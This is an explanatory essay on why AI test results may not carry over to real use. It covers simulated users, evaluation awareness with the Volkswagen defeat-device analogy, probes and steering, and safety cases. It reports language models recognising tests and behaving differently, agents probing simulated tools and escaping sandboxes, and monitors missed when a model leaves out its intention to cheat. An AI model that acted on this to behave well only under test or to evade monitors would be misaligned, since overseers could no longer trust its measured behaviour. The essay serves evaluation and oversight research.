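OpenAI's method needs a record of past conversations, and it stops after one reply. Developers usually test an agent through a whole task by having a second language model play the user. Several studies in 2026 compared these simulated users with people.

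The largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an imaginary airline and an imaginary shop. In 165 tasks, 451 people played the customer, and then 31 simulated users played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. People left things out and complained, and 29 per cent of their messages were short. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the customer, only 1 per cent of its messages were short, and it was polite about three times as often as people were.

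Zhou and colleagues tested whether telling a simulated user to behave more like a person would make the simulation more realistic. Across 50 tasks, some of the simulated user's habits became more human, but the agent's success rates moved further from those seen with real users. The researchers caution that this was a small first attempt.

An average can also hide errors that cancel. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 τ-bench tasks so that an agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged 50 per cent. The average with participants in the United States was close to that, at 45.2 per cent, but there were larger errors in both directions on some tasks. In tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time. In tasks where it had succeeded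 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with people 39 per cent of the time.

Part of the first gap may be due to chance. The researchers ran each task only five times to find its difficulty, and all five runs of a task with a true success rate of 15 per cent will fail 44 per cent of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap, because 39 per cent is below even the overall average.

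The simulated users also matched speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The agent was also less successful with the second group, at 39.4 per cent against 50.6 per cent, and a developer who relied on the simulation would probably have missed this difference.

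The people in these two studies were playing a part too, since the researchers had told them what to ask for. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The method resembles OpenAI's with the roles reversed. Chen cut each conversation before one of the customer's messages, had a language model write that message, and compared it with the customer's real one.

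The simulated customers closely resembled the people who eventually paid, but not those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted the sale in 25.1 per cent of messages, and their simulated counterparts in only 13.5 per cent. Telling the language model that it could lose interest made the simulated customers less keen overall, but the simulated buyers became too reluctant and the resistance still didn't come in the right places. Another language model classified the messages, though the result held when Chen replaced it with one from a different company.

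The choice of simulated user alone can change a test result considerably. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested the same agent on 375 business tasks, and its average score varied by 15.2 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. In 24.4 per cent of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken its own instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. These violations hardly affected the score, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. This matters for a test of data deletion, because an agent that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to delete something.

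Developers do not yet have a reliable way to grade simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three sets of tests for simulated users all failed to detect when one favoured a particular agent, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranking. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes simulated users calibrated to real ones. These came closer than standard simulated users to the human success rate of 61 per cent when the stronger language models played the user, but not when the weakest did.

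Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. A few paired trials can correct a robot simulation in the same way. They also warn that their findings may not extend to coding, so the company with the coding agent would need its own comparison.

### What a forecast with a measured error licenses

A developer with a record of past errors can state a forecast as a range. For GPT-5.4, half of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate, and 19 were within a factor of four. Suppose the coding company had the same record and its simulation predicted ten deletions per 100,000 tasks. If that were a fourfold underestimate, the real rate would be 40 per 100,000, still well below the company's limit of 100 (one in 1,000), but a 21-fold underestimate would put the real rate at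 210, over the limit.

Only one forecast in 20 was that bad, but it concerned the misuse of a tool, and deleting a customer's data is also a misuse of a tool. The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were also all underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind of error. The company should therefore allow a wider margin for deletion than the typical error suggests, at least until it has replayed its current agent on its own traffic and found that the simulated deletion rate matches the real one.

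With such a margin, a forecast can justify a claim about fairly common misbehaviour if the customers are like those in the sample and their tools haven't changed. It can also support the narrower claim that a new version will be better or worse than the old one, if the predicted change is large. It can't replace the check after release, which is the company's only way to find out whether this forecast was one of the inaccurate ones.

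Simulated deployments mostly cannot measure rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, finding no failures in a million simulated conversations rules out only rates above about three in a million. For rarer failures, OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke them.

New abilities pose a different problem, because old conversations contain only what people thought worth asking an older system. If the coding company's next agent can manage a customer's servers, none of the old sessions will include a request to shut one down, and a larger sample won't help. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a language model can do. The WildChat study gives some idea of what might happen. Its conversations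 came from a time when few people used language models as agents, and its forecasts were worst for that kind of work. A company launching its first agent has no old sessions, so it has to start with a pilot or simulated users.

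## Systems that behave differently when they recognise a test

A developer can test the right system many times in a realistic environment and still get a misleading result if the system can detect that it is being tested. The best-documented case comes from the car industry, where cars had to pass a laboratory test that imitated ordinary driving.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In a laboratory emissions test, a car follows a fixed schedule of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. The main American schedule lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. Its details are public, so that independent laboratories can repeat the test fairly.

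For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable measuring equipment. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had stayed below the limit in the standard test at a Californian government laboratory. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km, the second car averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, about 16 times the 0.016 grams per kilometre it had produced in the laboratory.

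The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, so cold starts could not explain the difference. But they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The third car met the limit on most routes and exceeded it about tenfold in the hills. A gap between laboratory and road results doesn't by itself show that a car recognises the test, because road driving may include conditions that the laboratory schedule leaves out.

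The two high emitters were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during them. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving, and Volkswagen sold about 590,000 vehicles with such software in the United States. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

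Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out the method from the software of the engine's computer, which Bosch had supplied.

1. When the engine starts, the software checks several temperatures and the air pressure. If they are within wide limits, it assumes that a test may be under way and keeps the engine in its clean mode.
2. As the car moves, the software compares the distance covered so far with the distance a car would have covered by that moment in each known test. Later versions stored seven such profiles.
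3. Once the car has strayed from every profile, the software rules out a test and switches to its mode for ordinary driving. A few other readings can also trigger the switch.

The software only had to recognise every test. If it also misclassified some real journeys as tests, the car ran clean for a while and nobody noticed. In the early 1990s, General Motors used the air conditioning as a cruder sign in its Cadillacs, because laboratories tested cars with it off. When the driver turned it on, the engine switched to a richer fuel mixture that pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit.

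Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the Volkswagens, because their emissions were low every time they were tested. Inspecting the software worked better. Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device, the regulators' term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them. They could find these devices because someone had written the switch into the program, which used one variable to record whether a test might be under way.

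### Europe moves the test onto the road

In 2011, four years before the scandal, the European Commission's research centre reported a significant gap between laboratory and road emissions, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). After Volkswagen admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the device, the European Union sped up its plans for a road test. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) defined "real driving emissions" as a vehicle's emissions "under its normal conditions of use", and provided for portable equipment to measure them.

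An EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, then introduced binding limits in two steps. The first allowed a diesel car to emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The second lowered this to 80 milligrams plus a margin for the portable equipment's measurement error.

The European Court of Auditors found that the road test had significantly reduced diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions. But this test too covers only a limited range of driving conditions, and the auditors warned that manufacturers might design cars to do well within that range while emissions outside it stayed high. They suggested that authorities could reduce this risk by also testing cars already in use under conditions outside the range.

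### Four meanings of evaluation awareness

Nobody writes a test detector into a language model, but training can produce something similar. Evaluation awareness covers four things that may or may not occur together. A model may be able to distinguish a test from real use, and it may represent the difference internally while it works, mention it in its output, or act on it. The software in the Volkswagens distinguished tests from normal driving, represented the difference internally and acted on it, but did not report it.

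Williams and colleagues measured how often a model recognises a test in their study of OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. They asked GPT-5.2, in a fresh session, whether each transcript of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of those from real ChatGPT conversations and 5.12 per cent of those from simulated deployment.

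Most of the clues were obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The false alarms in real traffic came mainly from people who were informally trying out ChatGPT or wanted help with schoolwork. These figures show what GPT-5.2 can work out when asked about a whole transcript, but not what it represented unprompted while it was doing the task.

The researchers also used automated monitors to read GPT-5.2's written reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will check or score the work. The table compares ordinary use with alignment tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's or user's wishes) and for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly).

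| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The two kinds of alignment test were about equally easy to recognise, but GPT-5.2's output mentioned the test over 20 times as often in one kind as in the other. The number of mentions is therefore a poor measure of how recognisable a test is.

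Smaller language models are worse at telling tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 models that anyone can download. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a model or person rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Training models to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

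Much of this ability to recognise tests was a response to style. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose style and purpose varied independently, the best score fell to 0.622. Two language models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 dropped to about chance, because they labelled almost anything written like a benchmark question as a test. A developer could keep such a system from detecting her tests by writing them in a different style. But a real customer who wrote in the style of a benchmark question would get the behaviour that the system shows in tests.

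### What happens inside and what comes out

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a distinction between tests and real use inside six open language models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, the model was told in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt as a direction, and scored new prompts by how far the activity lay along it. Researchers call this kind of measure a probe.

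At the best layer of each language model, the probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. A random direction did not do this. At some other layers the probe did worse than chance, which weakens the result. The real conversations and the test questions also differed in style, which could account for part of the score. In the Olmo family of language models, the separation existed before any training in how to answer requests, grew when that training began, and then stayed about the same.

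Heidari and colleagues then checked whether the language models mentioned being tested. They had GPT-5.4 grade 3,000 of each model's answers to questions from the honesty test for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Between 93.9 and 99.8 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of this, and at most 0.2 per cent clearly mentioned a test or adapted to one. GPT-5.4 may have missed some hints, because they told it to choose the lower level of awareness when in doubt.

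The probe also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation between the probe's scores and these mentions never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six language models it was no higher than with a random direction. Either the language models represent tests without mentioning them, or the probe measures something other than what causes the mentions. In both cases, a developer who finds no mention of a test in 10,000 runs can't conclude that the system failed to recognise one.

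Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 document by the AI company Anthropic, report that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of an advanced language model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. This seems the right decision, since good behaviour in those tests would have been weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. But without the warning those mentions provided, the evaluator would probably have given an assessment of a model that recognised the tests just as often.

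### Whether behaviour changes

Nayan and colleagues tested whether recognising a test changes how language models behave. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and varied only the framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, as one would expect if models behaved better in tests. But it fell further, to 12.2 per cent, when the prompt said the situation was real. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more cautious.

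The effect of framing varies widely between language models, and averages hide this. Of 140 combinations of language model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant change. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one language model's compliance by 30 percentage points, while the "real" and "graded" framings lowered compliance by up to 44 points in individual cases. Harmless requests with identical wording gave almost identical results, so the changes were not just noise in the test setup. The number of significant changes also depended heavily on the grading method, since a keyword search found only one and a language model acting as judge found 21.

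A separate experiment tested one small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 2,587 pairs of prompts. The model flatly refused 16.5 per cent of requests framed as real and 10.7 per cent of those framed as hypothetical. Ambiguous answers replaced nearly all the lost refusals, and full compliance rose only from 11.2 to 11.4 per cent, so counting only refusals would have exaggerated the danger.

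These experiments show that telling a language model what kind of situation it is in can change its behaviour, but not how often a model that works this out unaided will behave differently. Nayan and colleagues also found that different measures of evaluation awareness were mostly unrelated, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant. A developer therefore can't use a single awareness score to estimate how far behaviour will shift. Williams and colleagues offer some evidence from a larger language model, GPT-5.2. Their monitors judged that talk of tests and scoring influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, although this finding depends on the monitors reading the model's reasoning correctly.

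### How much a recognised test can hide

Suppose a system fails 0.1 per cent of the tasks it classes as tests and 2 per cent of all others. Suppose also that it classes 99 per cent of test tasks and 5 per cent of tasks in real use as tests, where "classes" means only that its behaviour depends on the distinction. It would then fail about 0.12 per cent of tasks in testing and 1.9 per cent in real use, so testing would understate its real failure rate by a factor of about 16.

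1. In testing, the failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.119 per cent.
2. In real use, it is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.905 per cent.
3. The real rate is therefore 16 times the measured one.

More runs don't reduce this error. After a million tests, the developer would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.112 to 0.126 per cent, which is narrow but far below 1.9 per cent. After *n* clean runs, the upper limit on the real failure rate is 3/*n* + *d*, where *d* is the gap between the sandbox and real use. A system that recognises the test adds to *d*.

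Suppose the company's coding agent never deletes data in tasks it classes as tests, but does so in 1 per cent of other tasks. With the same recognition rates, the agent would behave as it ordinarily does in only about 100 of the 10,000 sandbox tasks, so there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no deletions. If the company saw none, it would use the rule of three to estimate at most about 300 deletions in a million real tasks, but there would be about 9,500.

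The general formula is short. Let *a* be the share of tests that the system classes as tests, and *b* the share of real tasks that it classes as tests. Let *f* be its failure rate in tasks it classes as tests, and *g* its failure rate in the rest. Then

real failure rate − measured failure rate = (*a* − *b*)(*g* − *f*).

In the first example, the gap is 0.94 × 1.9, or about 1.79 percentage points. The gap is zero if the system is equally likely to classify tests and real tasks as tests, or if its behaviour doesn't depend on that classification.

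The gap can also be negative, meaning that the system behaves worse in tests than in use. If the "graded" and "real" framings of Nayan and colleagues had the same effect as recognition, *f* would be 13.2 per cent and *g* would be 12.2 per cent. With *a* and *b* as before, tests would overstate the average rate of harmful compliance by about 0.9 points. The error could still be large, in either direction, for some individual language models.

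The next table keeps the other figures from the first example and changes only how often the system recognises a test.

| Tests classed as tests | Measured failure rate | Real rate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.12% | 16 |
| 90% | 0.29% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1.05% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.05 |
| 5% | 1.91% | 1 |

A developer can therefore benefit from making her tests more realistic even if the system still recognises some of them. If it recognises only half, the error shrinks from a factor of 16 to less than two.

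Her estimate would improve further if she knew which tests the system had mistaken for real use. In 10,000 runs there would be about 100 of these, including about two failures, which matches the true rate of 2 per cent. But nobody has a reliable way to identify these runs. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks a test below a real conversation three times in ten, and systems mention being tested too rarely for that to help. The runs that the system mistook for real use might also differ in ways that affect the failure rate.

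### Making the test harder to recognise

Realistic material reduces *a*, and OpenAI's figures show that this can work well for ordinary chat. With a recognition rate of 5.12 per cent in the simulation and 5.38 per cent in use, the system in the example would appear to fail 1.903 per cent of the time and would actually fail 1.898 per cent of the time. In traditional tests with a recognition rate of 100 per cent, it would appear to fail only 0.1 per cent of the time.

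Real conversations rarely include the situations that alignment tests are meant to examine. Customers' chats hardly ever give an agent an opportunity to disable its own monitoring, for example, so test designers have to stage one, and it may look too convenient. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight or scoring in more than 60 per cent of runs. Realistic traffic therefore works best for testing common misbehaviour, and recognition remains a problem when testing for rare, deliberate misbehaviour.

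Coding agents are harder to test realistically because their tools are simulated too. Even if a judge who reads the transcript can't tell that the tools are simulated, the agent may find clues that the judge doesn't, because it can run commands, time the replies or look for files that any working computer would have.

The Volkswagen software defaulted to its test behaviour until it detected evidence of real driving. A language model with the same default would behave well in any sandbox that never provided evidence of real use. Then *a* would be close to 1 however realistic the sandbox looked, but *b* could be well below 1, because real use would eventually provide that evidence. There is no evidence that language models currently do this, but a low score from a detector would not rule it out.

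Europe responded by testing cars on real roads. The company with the coding agent could likewise run a pilot on real accounts, with backups. The agent would then have no simulation to detect, though it might notice the extra monitoring. A pilot also exposes real customers to the failures it is meant to find, so it is better suited to cases where the company can undo the agent's mistakes.

### Changing the internal representation

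A developer could also leave the test as it is and change how the language model represents it. In a technique called steering, she changes the model's internal activity while it writes by adding a direction like the one a probe finds. If this made the model represent the test as real use, the model should behave as it ordinarily does.

Heidari and colleagues tried steering on four language models. Pushing the activity towards "test" raised the average awareness grade by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction does influence what language models say. A developer needs to push the other way, towards "real use", but that did not reliably lower the grade. The grades were already close to zero, so they had little room to fall. Strong steering in either direction could damage the answers, and one language model sometimes returned nothing.

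The experiment measured what the language models said about tests, not how safely they behaved. Nayan and colleagues report that steering several layers at once changed results on three other tasks, while random changes of the same kind did not. They worked mainly with two small models from Google's Gemma family, which have about one billion and four billion parameters. It is not known whether steering would work on a system like GPT-5.2.

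Even successful steering breaks the first condition of the transfer assumption, because customers will use the unsteered system. A higher failure rate under steering might mean the system had behaved better because it recognised the test, or that steering made it less competent. The developer can check for the second explanation by steering equally strongly in random directions and by testing ordinary skills. A failure rate that stays low is harder to interpret, because it could mean the system behaves the same in tests and in use, or that it still recognised the test despite the steering.

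Steering is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the failure rate rises from 0.12 to 1 per cent under steering but not under the random controls, the developer has good reason to distrust the original figure, even if she doesn't know the real rate.

Training a language model to stop mentioning tests would be a mistake. The model would mention them less often, but its mentions are so weakly related to the internal signal that there is little reason to expect it to recognise tests less often. The developer would lose the warning that led the outside evaluator to withhold its assessment.

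### Equal detection and equal behaviour

OpenAI's simulated deployments and its real traffic look like tests about equally often, but this doesn't show that language models behave the same in both.

The overall detection rate does not show which tasks the system recognises as tests. Suppose that 2 per cent of a coding agent's tasks are requests to clean up files, and that it deletes something valuable in 10 per cent of these unless it classes them as tests. In real use it classes a random 5 per cent of all tasks as tests, so it deletes valuable data in 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.19 per cent of tasks. In the simulation it also classes 5 per cent of tasks as tests, but these include every clean-up request, because the imitation file system looks wrong whenever the agent inspects it closely. The simulation would then show no deletions of valuable data. To catch this, the company would have to compare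 detection rates in the simulation and in real use for each kind of task, especially the dangerous ones.

Behaviour can also differ for reasons unrelated to recognition. GPT-5.4 mentioned being evaluated about as often in the simulation (2.7 times per 100,000 replies) as in real use (2.2). Yet the same simulation made the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, mainly because of the simulated surroundings. Similar detection rates are good evidence that recognition isn't making a test misleading, but they don't rule out other causes.

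Comparing the failure rates themselves is more reliable when failures are fairly common and the company can undo them. In the first example, the tests predict about one failure in 1,000 real tasks, but there would be about 19. The company could see that the prediction was wrong without knowing whether the system had recognised the tests, just as Thompson and colleagues found the excess emissions before anyone had explained them. To fix the tests, it would need to find the reason by looking inside the system or varying the clues one at a time.

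## Safety cases that rest on simulated deployment

Suppose the company with the coding agent has a clean sandbox record, an estimate of the sandbox's error and some evidence that the agent rarely recognises the tests. Somebody still has to decide whether this is enough to release the agent. In many industries, the developer explains the reasoning for this decision in a safety case. Kelly (2003) describes how the practice changed safety regulation in Europe. Companies previously had to comply with detailed codes, but regulators came to expect them to argue, with evidence, that their systems were acceptably safe.

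### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a proposal for applying the practice to the most capable AI systems, lists four components of a safety case. The objectives are what must be true for the system to be safe enough. The arguments are reasons to think the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out where the case holds. Engineers also look for defeaters, which are claims that would undermine the argument if true.

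The coding company's objective might be that the agent deletes a user's data in fewer than one task in 1,000. The company's main evidence is 10,000 sandbox tasks without a deletion. Applying that evidence to customers' tasks requires the transfer assumption. The table lists possible evidence and a possible defeater for each of the assumption's five conditions.

| Premise | Evidence the company could offer | Possible defeater |
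|---|---|---|
| The released agent is the one tested | A comparison of the stored numbers, instructions and permissions | The product runs on different serving software |
| The surroundings respond as real ones would | Matching simulated and real rates for the current agent | The simulated tools never time out |
| The runs are numerous and varied enough | 10,000 tasks based on recent customer requests | Most of the tasks come from 200 templates |
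| The agent does not react to being tested | Similar detection rates in tests and in use, for each kind of task | The agent recognises the imitation file system |
| Nothing that matters changes later | A fixed version and regular checks | A new tool gives the agent access to live databases |

More sandbox runs would strengthen only the third premise. To support the other four, the company has to examine the product, its customers or the real tools.

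An author can also hide the transfer assumption in the scope of the safety case. A safety case that holds "wherever conditions match those of the test" is very hard to refute, but each customer must then find out whether their own conditions match. Kelly recommends Goal Structuring Notation, which sets out the argument as a diagram, because safety arguments are often poorly communicated. A reviewer can more easily spot a claim with no supporting evidence in a diagram.

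### From "cannot" to "will not"

*Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested that developers could start with arguments already implicit in their safety policies. They would test a system for dangerous abilities and, if it lacked them, argue that it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument also needs a transfer assumption, because an agent that can't break into a computer in a two-hour test might succeed if a user gives it a week and better tools. But developers can allow for this by giving the agent more time and help in the test than any user could. If the agent still fails, the unrealistic test supports their argument better than a realistic one would.

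The coding company can't argue this way about deletion, since any agent that can edit files can also destroy them. For more capable systems, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes arguing that effective safeguards are in place, or that the system will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. What an agent will do depends on what its users ask for, what its tools return and perhaps whether it recognises that it is being tested. Realism therefore matters more here, and the developer needs something like a simulated deployment to support the argument.

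Existing tests can be too weak to justify deployment even to a company's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some employees began using a language model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. OpenAI notes that a persistent system has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so a clean record on short tasks is weaker evidence of how the system will behave on long ones.

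### OpenAI's proposals for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

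The accompanying guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring during this training, but not deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They therefore do not apply test results to customers' use of the system, but they do involve applying results from one stage of training to the next. OpenAI suggests having checkpoints, saved versions of the system from partway through training, attack the sandbox so that engineers can find and close gaps. Training then continues and changes the system, so a sandbox that held one checkpoint might not hold a later, more capable one. Repeating the attacks during training shortens the period for which each result has to hold.

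The guidelines also recommend tracking whether systems recognise tests, and setting thresholds above which work must stop. Such a threshold is a defeater that the developer fixes in advance, so it is harder to explain away later. Its usefulness depends on how recognition is measured, because how often a system mentions a test is a poor guide to how often it recognises one.

OpenAI had already relied on findings from small systems carrying over to large ones. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned frontier training run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and tests to assess behaviour and validate its safeguards. This is sensible, since a failure in a small run is usually easier to contain. But as with the 1:100 model of a ship, somebody has to establish how the small case relates to the large one, and OpenAI's remark about new complexity at each level is a reason to doubt that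 the relation is simple.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to deployment. A system moves from research to use by employees and then by outside customers, with a safety review before each move. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The evidence includes tests of the system's alignment, tests of how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, and exercises in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to escape from their sandboxes. The evaluation at each stage applies this evidence to actual use.

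An outsider can't check a claim that something is "sufficient" without knowing what failure rate OpenAI would accept and how far off its tests have been before. The company's Deployment Simulation comes closer to providing this information for ordinary chat, because researchers have compared its predicted rates with real ones. Use by employees provides evidence about real work, but employees of an AI company are probably quicker than most customers to notice when an agent does something strange.

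### False isolation and a failed test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI systems had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Any safety case for running a dangerous test assumes isolation, and that assumption needs evidence just as a claim about the system's behaviour with customers does. Before every run, a developer could try to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox and call off the test if the attempt succeeds, though a failed attempt would show only that this one route is closed.

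False isolation also makes the results harder to interpret, because the test unintentionally mixes real surroundings with simulated ones. A developer would have to separate the runs that touched real systems before calculating a failure rate for the simulated runs.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable systems. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier systems without live internet access, and it monitors them in most internal and external deployments.

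Later in 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, saying that it holds back models that need more time to meet its safety standards. Justifying this decision took a much shorter argument than justifying a release would have, because one failing run can refute a claim of safety that a passing run can't establish.

Suppose the coding agent deletes data in 30 of 10,000 sandbox tasks, which is three times the company's limit. To justify a release, the company would have to show that the sandbox overstates the deletion rate at least threefold, but it could wait without showing this. The company also has some reason to expect the sandbox to understate the rate, because the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates.

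A pass is harder to judge when the developer has changed the system after an earlier failure, because the change may have fixed the general problem or only the cases in the test. The developer therefore needs new tests that nobody used while making the repairs, and should report how many versions failed before one passed.

### The weakest premise and the combined confidence

A reviewer then has to judge several premises at once. Singh and colleagues give a claim the lowest grade among its necessary supports, and they count a support as absent if the evidence for it is unclear. If two supports share the lowest grade, the developer has to improve both before the claim's grade can rise.

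The result depends on which supports the reviewer considers necessary. Singh and colleagues derive the list from the ways the system could cause harm and any applicable standards, and they don't allow anyone to drop a support because its grade is inconvenient. A developer can narrow the claim instead. In one of their examples, a detector spots attacks on SWaT, a physical water treatment testbed with real controllers. Although the equipment is real, claiming that the detector would protect a different water plant requires assuming that the attacks and results carry over. The evidence for that assumption is weak, so the claim is weak even if observation and containment on the testbed are strong. The testbed evidence can still support a claim about how the detector behaved there against those attacks.

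A safeguard can also change what support a claim needs. If the coding company keeps a copy of every file outside the agent's reach, its claim that no customer permanently loses data depends mainly on the copies. The simulated deletion rate then matters less, but the company has to test that it can restore the files. Singh and colleagues warn that a safeguard doesn't automatically raise the grade, and that it isn't independent if it relies on the same faulty information as the system it guards.

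The rule helps identify what to improve next, but it can overrate a long argument. A claim with fifty strong supports gets the same strong grade as a claim with five. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that strong grades don't prove that the supports are sufficient together.

Small doubts about the premises of a safety case add up. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the five premises in the company's safety case, and the premises are independent, the reviewer should be only about 77 per cent confident that all five are true.

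1. Each premise has a 5 per cent chance of being false.
2. The chance that at least one is false can't be more than the sum of these chances, which is 25 per cent.
3. The chance that all five are true is therefore at least 75 per cent, however the premises are related.
4. If the premises are independent, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

The chance that all the premises are true can't exceed the chance that the least certain one is, so here it is at most 95 per cent. It is that high only if anything that makes one premise false makes them all false.

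| Premises | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Five at 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Twenty at 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| Four at 99%, one at 60% | 56% | 58% | 60% |

In the last row, the weakest premise determines nearly all of the result, so the rule of Singh and colleagues works well. In the third row, no single premise stands out, and a reviewer who looked only for the weakest one would miss the problem.

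The agent might meet the objective even if one of the premises is false, so a figure of 77 per cent doesn't mean that it has a 23 per cent chance of being unsafe. Each percentage also has to express how likely the reviewer thinks it is that a premise is true. The 95 per cent in the rule of three is a different quantity, so she can't use it directly in this calculation.

*Managing frontier AI risk* describes using several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still help. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same harmful actions. If each of three layers independently misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all miss the same actions, one in ten gets through.

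Two monitors could easily share a weakness if both read the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI notes that a language model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat than when it leaves that intention out. An agent that left it out might get past both monitors at once, so the developer has to stage harmful actions with every layer switched on and count how many get through. The developer could justify multiplying the layers' separate miss rates only after finding that the layers fail independently.

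### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the best-known case against this approach. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she reserves the term "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe, and calls the broader category "assurance cases". Her main objection, given in her slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, is that someone can always argue that a system is safe, whether it is or not. People who set out to prove safety tend to look for evidence that supports it and interpret what they find accordingly, a tendency called confirmation bias. Leveson concludes that nobody should certify a system based on an argument for its safety.

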